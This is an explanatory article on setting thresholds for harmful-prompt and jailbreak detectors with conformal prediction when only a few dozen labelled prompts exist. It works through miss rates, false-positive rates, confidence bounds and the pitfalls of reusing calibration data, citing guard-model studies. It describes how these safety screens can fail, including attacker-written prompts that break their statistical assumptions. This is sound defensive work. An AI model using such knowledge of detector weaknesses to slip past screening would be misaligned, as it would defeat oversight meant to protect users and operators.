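# Conformal error rates for harmful-prompt detectors calibrated on very few examples

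## What does a conformal threshold promise about a harmful-prompt detector?

A harmful-prompt detector is a program that screens what people type into an AI system before the system answers. Companies that run chatbots use detectors to catch requests for things like malware or bomb-making instructions. Many detectors, called guard models, are themselves language models with extra training for the task. Others compare each new prompt with known harmful ones. Both kinds give each prompt a detector score, and a higher score means the prompt is more likely to be harmful. The operator picks a threshold, and the system flags every prompt that scores at or above it and lets the rest through.

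A detector's threshold affects both its miss rate, which is the share of harmful prompts it doesn't flag, and its false-positive rate, which is the share of benign prompts it flags. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false positives. An operator who wants to miss at most 10% of harmful prompts needs the score that 90% of them will reach, and nobody knows that score in advance.

The obvious way to choose a cut-off is to test the detector on labelled prompts. This works well enough with thousands of examples, but with a few dozen it is much less clear how reliable the cut-off is. Fitting a standard curve to the scores helps only if the scores follow that curve. Conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods that Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their collaborators developed from the late 1990s, needs no such curve. It yields an error rate that holds at any sample size,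 for any detector and any distribution of scores. Researchers now apply it to AI safety. For example, *Conf-Guard* (2026) attaches a conformal guarantee to the detection of jailbreaks (prompts worded to get round a model's safeguards) across multi-turn conversations.

The usual version, split conformal prediction, needs two separate collections of labelled prompts. The reference set is the material from which the team builds the detector. The calibration set plays no part in the building and serves only to fix the threshold. The separation matters because a detector tends to do better on examples it has already met. A harmful prompt from the reference set may score close to the maximum simply because the detector has a copy of it, and a threshold that rested on such scores would sit too high for harmful prompts that are new. (Whether a team with very few prompts can afford to keep two sets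 is a harder question.)

Suppose a team has a finished detector and a calibration set of 40 harmful and 400 benign prompts. The team wants to miss at most 10% of harmful prompts and would also like to flag at most 1% of benign ones.

### The rank argument

The guarantee rests on an assumption called exchangeability. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) defines a sequence of random quantities as exchangeable when every reordering of it has the same joint distribution. Less formally, the items were equally likely to come in any order. Independent draws from a single source meet this condition, and so do draws without replacement from a fixed pool, even though they are not independent. For the detector, exchangeability means that if somebody shuffled the 40 harmful calibration prompts together with the next harmful prompt to arrive, nothing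 about the prompts would reveal which one was new. The assumption can fail, e.g. when later prompts come from a different source or when an attacker writes them with the detector in mind.

The team fixed the detector beforehand, so it scores all 41 harmful prompts in the same way, and their scores are exchangeable too. If no two scores are equal and they are sorted from lowest to highest, the new prompt's score has probability 1/41 of landing in each of the 41 positions. This is true regardless of the shape of the score distribution or how good the detector is.

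The rest is counting. Let n be the number of harmful calibration prompts, and put the threshold at the k-th lowest of their scores. The detector misses the new prompt exactly when the new score falls below that threshold. This happens when fewer than k calibration scores lie beneath the new one, i.e. when the new score takes one of the k lowest positions among all n + 1. The probability of a miss is therefore

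k / (n + 1).

For a target miss rate α and n harmful examples, the team takes the largest whole number k that does not exceed α(n + 1). Here α is 0.10 and n is 40, so α(n + 1) is 4.1 and k is 4. The team sets the threshold at the 4th-lowest of its 40 harmful scores and flags everything at or above it. The average miss rate is then 4/41, or about 9.8%. Using the 5th-lowest score would raise it to 5/41, or about 12.2%, which is over the target.

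The conformal rule lets only three of the 40 calibration prompts fall below the threshold, a miss rate of 7.5% on the calibration set itself. This is stricter than the 10% target to compensate for choosing the threshold by looking at those same 40 scores. A team could easily allow four instead, since 10% of 40 is 4, but that would put the threshold at the 5th-lowest score and raise the expected miss rate on new prompts to 12.2%. With 4,000 calibration prompts, being off by one place would make almost no difference.

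The literature states this rule with the scores reversed. In *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, Angelopoulos and Bates (2022) use scores that are high when an example fits its label badly. A harmful prompt fits its label badly when its detector score is low. Their rule takes the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, counting from the lowest. Here that is the 37th-lowest of the 40 reversed scores, which is the 4th-lowest detector score. They also use the term coverage for the probability that the rule is right about a new case. For harmful prompts, coverage is one minus the miss rate, so it is 37/41 here.

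The bound still holds when scores are tied. The system flags prompts that score exactly at the threshold, so ties can only lower the miss rate, making 4/41 an upper bound instead of the exact value.

The figure of 4/41, about 9.8%, is an average over both the new prompt and all the calibration sets that the team might have drawn. Statisticians call such a guarantee marginal. The team has only one calibration set, and when n is 40, the true miss rate of the threshold it uses may be well above or below 9.8%.

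### The same rule as a p-value

Many papers state the method through conformal p-values. For a new prompt with score s, the p-value against the harmful calibration prompts is

(1 + the number of harmful calibration scores at or below s) / (n + 1).

A small p-value means the prompt scores unusually low for a harmful one. The system lets a prompt through when the p-value is at most 0.10 and flags it otherwise, which is equivalent to the 4th-lowest-score rule. For example, a prompt that outscores two of the 40 harmful prompts has a p-value of 3/41, about 0.07, and goes through, while one that outscores six has a p-value of 7/41, about 0.17, and is flagged.

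The 1 in the numerator counts the new prompt itself, so the smallest possible p-value with 40 calibration prompts is 1/41, or 2.4%. Without it, a prompt that scored below all 40 would get a p-value of zero, which is more certainty than 40 examples can justify. If a team wants a 1% miss rate from 40 harmful prompts, k is zero, so no calibration score is low enough to serve as the threshold and the rule flags everything. At a 1% target, the rule needs at least 99 harmful prompts before it can let any prompt through.

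The same reasoning applies to the benign prompts, counting down from the highest score. The p-value of a new prompt with score s is (1 + the number of benign calibration scores at or above s) / 401. For a false-positive rate of 1%, 0.01 × 401 is 4.01, so k is again 4, and the system flags only scores strictly above the 4th-highest benign score. A new benign prompt is flagged with probability at most 4/401, just under 1%. Angelopoulos and Bates present this version as outlier detection. It needs only benign examples.

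### Two thresholds that may not agree

The 40 harmful prompts bound only the miss rate, because the rank argument applies to a new harmful prompt ranked among other harmful prompts. Benign prompts should score far lower and are not exchangeable with harmful ones, so the harmful prompts' scores don't limit how many benign prompts score above the threshold. Likewise, the 400 benign prompts bound only the false-positive rate. In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) calibrated phishing filters on 2,000 legitimate emails. They state explicitly that the method controls how often legitimate mail triggers an intervention but guarantees nothing about recall, the share of phishing emails that the filter catches.

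If the team pooled all 440 prompts and calibrated once for a 10% overall error rate, the result would be nearly useless. Harmful prompts make up 40 of the 440, or 9.1%, so a system that never flagged anything would be wrong about 9.1% of prompts drawn in that proportion. It would meet the target while missing every harmful prompt. Calibrating each label separately prevents this. It also means that neither error rate depends on how common harmful prompts are. If their share of the traffic doubles but they are of the same kind as before, the bound of 4/41 still holds.

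The two calibrations produce two thresholds, but a system can use only one. Say the 4th-lowest harmful score is 0.70 and the 4th-highest benign score is 0.55. Any threshold above 0.55 and up to 0.70 then meets both targets. If the scores are reversed, with 0.55 for the harmful prompts and 0.70 for the benign ones, a threshold of 0.55 keeps the miss rate down but may flag far more than 1% of benign prompts. Raising it above 0.70 limits false alarms but gives up the bound on misses. Whatever the threshold, a score of 0.60 is unremarkable for both harmful and benign prompts. The team can send prompts that score between 0.55 and 0.70 to human reviewers, relax one of its targets, or get a better detector.

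This conflict is normal for demanding targets, and calibration can reveal it but not remove it. *Iris Content Guard* (2026), which introduces a detector of that name, set each model's threshold to flag at most 5% of safe requests. The new detector did best, catching 78.6% of harmful requests and missing 21.4%, while the runner-up, Qwen3.8-27B, caught 66.1%. With any of the models, an operator who insisted on a 10% miss rate on that test would have had to accept more than 5% false positives.

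Operators also care about precision, the share of flags that are correct, which neither error rate gives them. Suppose one threshold happens to give a miss rate of exactly 10% and a false-positive rate of exactly 1%. On traffic with the same mix as the calibration set, 40 harmful prompts to 400 benign, the system flags 36 harmful prompts and 4 benign ones, so 90% of its flags are correct. Now suppose only one prompt in a thousand is harmful. Out of 100,000 prompts, the system flags 90 of the 100 harmful ones and 999 of the 99,900 benign ones. Only about 8% of its flags are then correct, even though both error rates are unchanged.

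Bista and colleagues measured the same effect with a BERT classifier, a small language model they fine-tuned to spot bad emails. With one conformal threshold, precision was 0.994 on a test set where about half the emails were bad, and fell to 0.776 when they cut the share of bad emails to 2%. To predict precision, an operator needs an estimate of how common harmful prompts are, which a hand-assembled calibration set does not provide.

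### Valid and useless

A system that flags every prompt has a miss rate of zero. Nobody would deploy it, but it satisfies the guarantee on harmful prompts at the 10% target, or any other miss-rate target, without using a detector.

A less extreme case is a detector whose scores are random noise. Setting the threshold at the 4th-lowest of the 40 harmful scores still gives an average miss rate of 4/41, because the rank argument doesn't depend on the detector's quality. But benign prompts draw their scores from the same noise, so on average 37/41 of them also reach the threshold, and the system flags about 90% of all prompts. Angelopoulos and Bates note more generally that the guarantee always holds, but its usefulness depends mainly on the score. A stated miss rate should therefore always be accompanied by the false-positive rate measured at the same threshold. The team can get a fair estimate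 of that rate from the share of its 400 benign prompts that the threshold flags.

In the *Iris Content Guard* tests, two detectors with nearly equal F1 scores performed very differently under the same error limit. F1 combines precision and recall at a model's default verdict, and on requests a DeepSeek model scored 88.5% and the new detector 88.8%. When false positives were limited to 5%, the DeepSeek model caught 46.6% of harmful requests and the new detector caught 78.6%. The paper explains that the weaker detector's scores tend to cluster near 0 or 1, so a threshold high enough to avoid flagging safe requests also misses many harmful ones.

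Coarse scores cause a related problem. When Bista and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a probability that an email was phishing, it returned only ten distinct values across the whole corpus. Many emails therefore shared each score, and a threshold must flag all the emails with the same score or none of them. With a target of 1% false positives, the conformal threshold produced a false-positive rate of 0.1% and caught only 56.4% of the phishing emails. This met the guarantee, but Bista and colleagues judged the filter unfit to deploy at that setting, which seems right. Averaging three runs of the model with some randomness in its answers produced 105 distinct scores and caught 73.2% of the phishing emails, with 0.5% false positives. Breaking ties at random caught 80.0%, but 17.2% of the decisions then depended on the random draw, which is hard to justify to the people who sent the emails.

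### A threshold is not a probability

Detector scores often look like probabilities. If a guard model returns 0.93, an operator might read that as a 93% chance of harm, and hope to skip the steps above and simply flag any prompt that is more likely harmful than not. Scores that can be read this way are called well calibrated, meaning that about 93% of all prompts that score about 0.93 are harmful. This sense of calibration has little to do with the calibration set used to fix a threshold.

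Guard models' confidence scores have often been poorly calibrated. In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine open models on 12 public datasets. They grouped each model's verdicts into bins by confidence, measured the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaged the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight. They rate an average gap above 10 percentage points as poor. Among the six models they could test on prompts, the gap ranged from 14.4 points for WildGuard to 28.5 for the original Llama-Guard. The usual fault was overconfidence. On one large test set, most verdicts from WildGuard and two of the Llama-Guard models came with 90% to 100% confidence, whether or not their accuracy justified it. Calibration was worse on jailbreak prompts, where WildGuard had a gap of 34.9 points despite an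 F1 of 92.8%. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may do better, but the results are a good reason not to assume that a guard model's score is an accurate probability.

Miscalibration does not affect the guarantee of a conformal threshold, because the threshold depends only on the order of the scores. If an overconfident detector squeezes its harmful scores into the range from 0.95 to 1, the same score is still 4th-lowest, and the 4/41 figure still holds. Angelopoulos and colleagues state the general rule that an increasing transformation of a list changes its k-th lowest value but leaves it the k-th lowest. The standard repairs for miscalibration are increasing transformations. Temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw outputs by a constant, reduced WildGuard's average gap from 14.4 to 14.0 points and Llama-Guard's from 28.5 to 26.3 in tests by Liu and colleagues.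 When the verdict is either safe or unsafe, temperature scaling cannot change which of two prompts scores higher, so a team that rescaled its detector and then recalibrated the threshold would flag the same prompts as before.

Even perfect calibration would not guarantee a particular miss rate. If one prompt in a hundred is harmful and a detector scores every prompt 0.01, its scores are perfectly calibrated but do not distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. A cut-off at 0.5 would miss every harmful prompt.

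People also make the reverse mistake of reading a conformal p-value as the probability that a prompt is harmful or benign. In the example with one harmful prompt in a thousand, every flagged prompt has a p-value of at most 0.01 against the benign calibration set, yet about 92% of flagged prompts are benign. The p-value measures only how often a benign prompt would score at least this high. An operator who needs the chance that a particular prompt is harmful, say to weigh the downside of refusing it, needs a calibrated probability rather than a conformal threshold.

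Recalibrating scores is no substitute for a conformal threshold when the goal is to hold an error rate. Bista and colleagues tried both on Claude Sonnet 4, which returned 11 distinct scores, with a target of 1% false positives. A threshold they tuned on a separate validation set gave 4.0%. The rate stayed at 4.0% with temperature scaling and with isotonic regression, a more flexible way of turning scores into probabilities, because with so few distinct scores neither method moved the cut-off past a single email. The conformal threshold gave 0.8%, but the share of bad emails caught fell from 93.8% to 87.5%.

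## How many calibration prompts does a reliable error rate need?

The rank rule gives a usable threshold unless α(n + 1) is less than 1, in which case the system has to flag everything. The smallest workable n is therefore 1/α − 1, which is 9 harmful prompts for a 10% miss rate, 19 for 5%, 99 for 1% and 999 for 0.1%.

Nine prompts are too few for most purposes. The threshold is the lowest of the nine scores, and the expected miss rate is 1/10, which matches the conformal guarantee. But that figure is an average over every set of nine prompts the team might have collected. For one set in 20, the threshold misses more than 28% of harmful prompts.

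With 40 prompts the risk is smaller, and the team can calculate it by assuming that the calibration prompts and all later prompts are independent draws from one source. This assumption is slightly stronger than exchangeability, and 40 rewordings of a handful of requests would not satisfy it.

### How far a single threshold can stray

Once the team has its 40 harmful prompts, the threshold is fixed, and so is its true miss rate, the share of all harmful prompts from that source that score below it. Nobody can observe this rate directly, but its distribution over the possible calibration sets has an exact formula that doesn't depend on the detector.

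For any score t, let F(t) be the share of all harmful prompts that score below t. This is also the miss rate of a threshold placed at t. Now replace each of the 40 calibration scores with its F value. A randomly drawn harmful prompt is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking of harmful prompts, so if no two scores are equal, its F value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The replacement also keeps the scores in order. The miss rate at the k-th lowest score is therefore the k-th smallest of n random numbers between 0 and 1. That quantity follows a Beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k, and its density at a miss rate of p is proportional to

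p^(k − 1) × (1 − p)^(n − k).

The first factor accounts for the k − 1 numbers that must fall below p, and the second for the n − k that must fall above it.

In the running example, k is 4 and n is 40, so the true miss rate follows Beta(4, 37). Its mean is 4/41, which is the average guarantee, and its standard deviation is 4.6 percentage points. For 90% of calibration sets, the true miss rate is between about 3.5% and 18.3%.

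A simple count gives the chance of exceeding any particular miss rate p. The 4th-smallest number is above p exactly when at most three of the 40 numbers are below it. Each number is below p with probability p, independently of the others, so the chance is a binomial sum:

P(true miss rate > p) = Σ C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j), for j from 0 to k − 1.

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n. At p = 0.10 the four terms are 0.015, 0.066, 0.142 and 0.200, so the true miss rate exceeds the 10% target in about 42% of draws. It exceeds 15% in about 13% of draws and 20% in about 3%.

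Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, proved that this sum is exact when the scores are continuous and an upper bound otherwise, so ties cannot weaken this guarantee or the average one. Hulsman (2022), in *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction*, gives the equivalent result that coverage with tied scores is at least as good as the Beta distribution predicts. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) explains that the average guarantee controls only the mean of this distribution, while the tail determines how often a team gets an unfavourable calibration set.

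With more calibration prompts, the miss rate becomes slightly more likely to exceed the 10% target. The chance rises from 39% with 9 prompts to 42% with 40, 45% with 100 and 48% with 1,000, because the distribution becomes more symmetric around a mean close to 10%. But the overshoot tends to get smaller. With 9 prompts, one calibration set in 20 gives a miss rate above 28%, and that threshold falls to 18% with 40 prompts, 15% with 100 and just under 12% with 1,000. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest that about 1,000 calibration points are enough for most purposes, since coverage then typically lies between 88% and 92% for a 90% target.

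The error rate still varies somewhat between runs at that size. Vovk ran the method eight times on Spambase, a standard collection of emails, using a different random split each time, with 999 calibration emails and a 5% target error rate for each label. The error rate on spam averaged 5.15% but ranged from 2.86% to 7.92% across runs. Part of that spread comes from the limited number of test emails.

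When an operator audits a deployed detector, the number of misses reflects both uncertainty about the threshold and chance variation in the next batch. In the running example, the next 100 harmful prompts will contain 9.8 misses on average, with a standard deviation of about 5.4 under the Beta-binomial distribution, which includes both sources of variation. If the true miss rate were known to be 9.8%, the standard deviation would be only 3.0. *Conformal Tradeoffs* (Zwart, 2026) uses the Beta-binomial distribution to predict the range of error rates in future monitoring periods.

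### Asking for 95% confidence

A team that will calibrate only once may prefer a guarantee about the specific threshold it will use. Under the high-confidence guarantee, the true miss rate is at most α with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, so δ is 0.05 for 95% confidence. The team evaluates the binomial sum at p = α for each k and takes the largest k for which the sum is at most δ.

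The safest threshold available is the lowest harmful score. With k = 1 the sum has a single term, (1 − α)^n, which is the chance that all n calibration prompts avoid the lowest-scoring fraction α of harmful prompts. If even this exceeds δ, no calibration score will do. The smallest workable set must therefore satisfy

n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

At 95% confidence this is roughly 3/α, or three times what the average guarantee needs.

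| Target miss rate | Fewest harmful prompts, average guarantee | Fewest harmful prompts, 95% confidence | Threshold from 40 prompts, average guarantee | Threshold from 40 prompts, 95% confidence |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 | 4th-lowest score | lowest score |
| 5% | 19 | 59 | 2nd-lowest score | none |
| 1% | 99 | 299 | none | none |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 | none | none |

The 5% row shows the difference most clearly. Setting the threshold at the 2nd-lowest of the 40 scores guarantees an average miss rate of 2/41, or 4.9%, but the true rate is above 5% in about 40% of draws. Using the lowest score instead reduces that to 13% of draws, which is still too many for 95% confidence, and the threshold can't be set at any lower score. Some of the published trials on safety classifiers, with 15 to 60 calibration conversations, are in this range.

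For the 10% target, the team has four thresholds to consider.

| Threshold, from 40 harmful prompts | Average miss rate | Chance that the true miss rate exceeds 10% | Miss rate not exceeded in 95% of draws |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Lowest score | 2.4% | 1.5% | 7.2% |
| 2nd-lowest | 4.9% | 8.0% | 11.3% |
| 3rd-lowest | 7.3% | 22.3% | 14.9% |
| 4th-lowest | 9.8% | 42.3% | 18.3% |

The 2nd-lowest score narrowly fails at 95% confidence, though it would pass at 90%. The lowest score passes easily, because the confidence can only change in steps when there are so few scores to choose from. With 46 harmful prompts, the team could use the 2nd-lowest score at 95% confidence, and with 61, the 3rd-lowest. It would need 76, almost twice as many as it has, to use the 4th-lowest.

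The safer threshold flags more benign prompts. If the 4th-lowest harmful score is again 0.70 and the lowest is 0.45, lowering the threshold from 0.70 to 0.45 also flags every benign prompt that scores in between. A threshold at the lowest score also depends entirely on one prompt. If a harmless question is mislabelled as harmful, it may well have the lowest score and so determine the threshold.

The 400 benign prompts are ten times as numerous as the harmful ones, but their 1% target is ten times as strict, so their error rate is about as unreliable. With the threshold just above the 4th-highest benign score, the true false-positive rate exceeds 1% in about 43% of draws and stays below about 1.9% in 95% of them. To have 95% confidence in the 1% target, the team would have to flag only prompts that score higher than all 400. Asking for high confidence on both error rates therefore pushes the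 two thresholds towards each other and makes a conflict more likely. Reliability depends in each case on the product αn, the expected number of errors on the calibration set, which is 4 for both labels.

Simpler formulas exist, but they need more data for the same guarantee. Vovk gives one that adds √(ln(1/δ) / 2n) to the average target. For 40 prompts and 95% confidence, this term is 19 percentage points, so the formula bounds the miss rate of the team's conformal threshold at about 29%, while the exact calculation gives 18.3%. To guarantee a 10% rate with this formula, a team would need well over 150 harmful prompts instead of 29. The exact binomial sum is worth using at small sample sizes, and any statistics package can compute it.

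### The umbrella algorithm and its relatives

Researchers in classification reached the same threshold rule through the Neyman-Pearson approach, named after a classic theory of hypothesis testing. This approach limits the more serious of two errors and then minimizes the other. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) presents an "umbrella algorithm" that does this for any classifier that produces a score.

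For a harmful-prompt detector, the serious error is a miss. The algorithm randomly sets aside half of the harmful prompts and trains the detector on the other half and the benign prompts. It then scores the prompts it set aside and uses the binomial sum above to compute each possible threshold's "violation rate", the chance that the true miss rate exceeds α. Among the thresholds with a violation rate of at most δ, it picks the one that flags the fewest prompts. A user can also repeat the procedure over several random splits and let the resulting detectors vote. Simulations support this, but the proof covers only a single split. A team with a finished detector can skip the training and use all its calibration prompts to set the threshold.

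Tong and colleagues show what goes wrong without the correction. They simulated 1,000 datasets of 1,000 points each, half of them on average from the class that mattered, and tuned a threshold on each dataset until the observed error was no more than 5%. The true error was below 5% in only about half of the datasets. Five-fold cross-validation, which averages the observed error over five portions of the data, did no better. The umbrella algorithm kept the true error below 5% in at least 95% of them. (Their discussion gives a minimum of 45 cases for a 10% limit at 95% confidence and 29 for a 5% limit at 90% confidence. Their own formula gives these two numbers the other way round.)

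One of their applications has about as few serious cases as a small safety team might have. Only 60 of the 6,365 records used to forecast state-led mass killings came before one. They suggest that a forecaster who wants to keep false alarms below 40% might reasonably accept missing up to 20% of killings, at 90% confidence. These figures may be disappointing, but they are realistic with only a few dozen rare cases.

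Sometimes there are too few examples to meet even the minimum. Tong, Xia and colleagues (2020), in *Neyman-Pearson classification*, discuss a lung cancer dataset with 31 cases of the rarer type, when a 5% limit on the error rate at 95% confidence needs 59. They offer a threshold with no minimum sample size, but it assumes that the measurements in both classes follow normal distributions with the same covariance. The method relies on this assumption to estimate the part of the distribution where there is no data. Detector scores often pile up near 0 and 1, so the assumption would be a strong one for them, and 40 prompts are too few to check it in the tail, where it matters.

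The mathematics predates both conformal prediction and the umbrella algorithm. Hulsman recounts that in 1941 Samuel Wilks worked out how to choose two ranked values from a sample so that a stated share of the population lies between them with a stated confidence. Statisticians call these values tolerance limits, and a conformal threshold with a high-confidence guarantee is a one-sided tolerance limit for detector scores. Vovk points out that classical statistics already had both guarantees, since one kind of tolerance region covers a stated share of the population on average and another covers it with a stated confidence.

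A threshold chosen for one guarantee also satisfies a form of the other. Hulsman shows that a threshold chosen for high confidence also has an average miss rate of at most k/(n + 1), which is 2.4% for the lowest of 40 scores. A threshold chosen for its average miss rate also satisfies a high-confidence guarantee, but with a weaker limit, such as the 18.3% in the second table. The team can therefore keep the 4th-lowest score as long as it reports that the miss rate is at most 18.3% at 95% confidence.

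### Choosing the rank before seeing the scores

The 18.3% figure is also the upper Clopper-Pearson limit for 3 misses in 40 trials. Clopper-Pearson limits, which date from 1934, are exact confidence limits for an unknown proportion, and they come from the same binomial sum. But the two methods are used to answer different questions, and a team that confuses them can make mistakes.

Suppose a vendor ships a detector with its threshold already set to 0.50, and a team finds that it misses three of 40 fresh harmful prompts. The Clopper-Pearson upper limit on the miss rate at this existing threshold is 18.3%, at 95% confidence. A conformal method instead fixes a rank in advance and uses the data to set the threshold.

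Coppola and Mazo (2025), in *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals*, criticise several papers on the safety of control systems for using the conformal guarantee to estimate the failure rate of a fixed system. Their counterexample has two calibration cases and a score that is either 0 or 1, but it works equally well with 40 cases. Suppose a guard model answers only "safe" or "unsafe" and misses 15% of harmful prompts, and the team sets the threshold at the lowest score among its 40 harmful calibration prompts. Almost every calibration set contains at least one missed prompt, so the threshold drops to the "safe" score and the system flags everything. In about 0.15% of draws, the guard catches all 40 and the deployed system misses 15% of harmful prompts. The guarantee of a miss rate of at most 10% at 95% confidence holds easily, but only because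 the system nearly always flags everything. It does not show whether the guard model itself misses more than 10% of harmful prompts.

For the same reason, the team must choose k before it looks at the scores. The stated confidence no longer holds if the team picks a threshold because its result looks good and then quotes the guarantee as though the rank had been fixed all along. In *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026) calculate how much weaker the guarantee becomes when the choice is left open. They split the 5% allowance for error evenly over every possible number of misses, from 0 to n. With 40 prompts there are 41 possibilities, and the limit after three misses rises from 18.3% to about 28%. Writing down the target, the confidence level and the rank beforehand avoids this increase.

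### Does the average guarantee mislead people?

Two papers from 2025 argue that it does when data are scarce. Both start by noting that people advertise conformal prediction as valid for any sample size. This is true of the error rate averaged over possible calibration sets, but it is easy to misread as a guarantee about the particular threshold in use.

Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* that the average guarantee describes a hospital that keeps recalibrating its diagnostic model with fresh data, not one that calibrates it once and then uses it on many patients. They tested this on images of colon tissue with a target of 90% coverage, meaning that the model's set of possible tissue types should include the right one 90% of the time. They repeated the calibration with many separate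 sets of 10, 50 and 200 images. Average coverage was above 90%, but with 10 images, 19% of the calibrations had coverage below 85%. With 200 images, this shortfall disappeared.

These results are almost exactly what the Beta law predicts. It gives a 19.7% chance of coverage below 85% with 10 calibration images, and between 1% and 2% with 200. The experiment therefore doesn't reveal a defect in the theory, and a hospital could have calculated the risk without any images. But the complaint is still valid in practice, because a clinician who hears "90%, whatever the sample size" will not guess that, with 10 images, about one calibration in five gives coverage below 85%.

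*Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) addresses engineering problems, where one data point may require a computationally demanding simulation. In its example with 100 calibration points and a 90% target, around 46% of predictors have coverage below 90%, and around 10% have coverage below 86%. Even a large dataset can leave small calibration sets if a team wants a separate guarantee for each region of an aircraft, and a safety team would have the same problem if it wanted a separate miss rate for each type of harm. With 10 prompts in each of four categories and a 10% target miss rate, the team could set a threshold for every category under the average guarantee, but for none of them if it wanted 95% confidence that the miss rate was within the target.

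Their remedy is to choose a minimum acceptable coverage and a confidence level, then use the Beta distribution to find the right rank. They present this as a new guarantee, although it has the same form as the one Vovk proved in 2012 and uses the same ranking argument as Wilks's tolerance limits. Their free software is probably the more useful contribution. They acknowledge that their predictors are more conservative, and suggest that users who find them too cautious lower the minimum coverage or the confidence. With large calibration sets, the two guarantees give nearly the same threshold.

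Kladny and colleagues say that high-confidence guarantees become useful only with very large calibration sets. That seems too strong for a 10% target. A team with 100 harmful prompts can hold the miss rate to 10% at 95% confidence by using the 5th-lowest score as the threshold, whereas a guarantee on the average miss rate would allow the 10th-lowest. Whether the extra false positives are tolerable depends on the detector. The claim is more plausible for a 1% target, because the same confidence requires at least 299 harmful prompts, and with exactly 299 the team has to use the lowest score.

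They also say that their criticism does not generally apply to some related methods, such as risk-controlling prediction sets, which choose their settings from the start to meet a limit with high confidence. Hulsman shows that when the only thing measured is whether the system made an error, one such method produces the same prediction sets as split conformal prediction with the high-confidence rank. So the objection is to relying on the average guarantee after a single calibration, and a team can address it by changing k.

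There is still a good case for the average guarantee. It is exact or nearly so, since Angelopoulos and Bates show that without ties, average coverage exceeds its target by at most 1/(n + 1). It needs only exchangeability, whereas the Beta law also needs independent draws. It also gives a threshold at sample sizes where the alternative gives none, and Vovk concludes that with a small dataset one has to be content with it or give up on formal guarantees. If every missed prompt does about the same amount of damage, the expected number of misses is arguably the right thing to control, because a threshold that does better than the target in some draws makes up for one that does worse in others.

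This last argument is weaker for a single deployment. Before calibration, every harmful prompt has the same 4/41 chance of being missed. But all the prompts in a deployment face the same threshold, so an unlucky calibration set affects all of them, and more traffic does not average out the error. An operator who has promised a client or a regulator a miss rate below 10% will have broken that promise in 42% of calibration draws.

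Frequent recalibration averages out much of the variation in miss rate caused by the choice of calibration prompts. Suppose the team collects 40 new harmful prompts each month and resets the threshold using only those. If the number of harmful prompts in the traffic is steady, the expected miss rate over the year is still 9.8%, but its standard deviation falls from 4.6 percentage points to 1.3. A vendor that calibrates detectors separately for many customers gets the same benefit overall, but an individual customer does not. Vovk notes that the average guarantee is especially strong in online use, where each new case joins the data once its label is known.

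A team that can collect 40 harmful prompts a month might do better to keep the old ones. After a year it would have 480, and if the source had not changed, the true miss rate of a single threshold set from all of them would have a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. That is nearly as stable as the yearly average, and it applies to the threshold in use.

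## Can the same few prompts build the detector and set its threshold?

So far the team has used its 40 harmful prompts only to set the threshold, which is fine if someone else has built the detector. A team that has to build its own will want prompts for that too, and may be tempted to use the same 40 for both.

A simple detector can use an embedding model, which turns each prompt into a list of numbers. Prompts with similar meanings get lists that point in similar directions. The detector scores a prompt by its cosine similarity to the nearest harmful prompt in a reference set, so a prompt identical to one in the set scores 1. This kind of detector needs no training, which makes it attractive to a team with very little data.

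### When a prompt matches itself

If the same 40 prompts serve as the reference set and the calibration set, each calibration prompt matches itself and scores exactly 1. The threshold, set at the 4th-lowest score, is therefore also 1, and the system flags only exact copies of the reference prompts. It misses a new harmful prompt that scores 0.8, for example. The miss rate is zero on the calibration set but close to 100% on new harmful prompts.

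The 41 prompts are still exchangeable, but their scores are not. The detector compares each old prompt with a set that contains it, and the new prompt with a set that doesn't. The false-positive bound survives, because the 400 benign prompts played no part in building this detector. (If the detector scored prompts by their distance from benign references, reuse would damage the false-positive rate instead.)

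Other detectors memorise less, so the error is harder to notice. *JBShield* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a jailbreak detector that reads the internal activations of the model it protects. It uses 30 benign and 30 harmful prompts to find the main direction in which the two groups' activations differ, and 30 jailbreaks of a given type to find a second direction that separates them from plain harmful requests. It flags a prompt whose activations align closely enough with both directions. The method then uses the same 90 prompts to set the two thresholds, at the values that best separate the groups.

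Each prompt has only a small influence on these directions, and the detector averages 95% accuracy across nine attacks and five models. But the procedure gives no bound on the miss rate, because the prompts that set the thresholds also shaped the scores. Adding prompts did not reliably help. On the model Mistral-7B, accuracy on jailbreaks collected from social media fell from 90% with 10 prompts of each kind to 81% with 50, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to overfitting.

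### Splitting 40 prompts in two

The standard fix is to split the prompts at random, with 20 for the reference set and 20 for calibration. At a 10% target, α(n + 1) is 2.1, so the team uses the 2nd-lowest calibration score and gets an average miss rate of 2/21, or 9.5%. The average is no worse than before, but the standard deviation of the true miss rate rises from 4.6 to 6.3 percentage points, and the limit it stays within in 95% of draws rises from 18.3% to 21.6%. The team can no longer get a 10% limit at 95% confidence, which takes 29 calibration prompts.

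The detector also gets worse. With only 20 references, a new harmful prompt is less likely to have a close neighbour, so harmful prompts score lower, closer to benign ones. Calibration then lowers the threshold, which causes more false positives.

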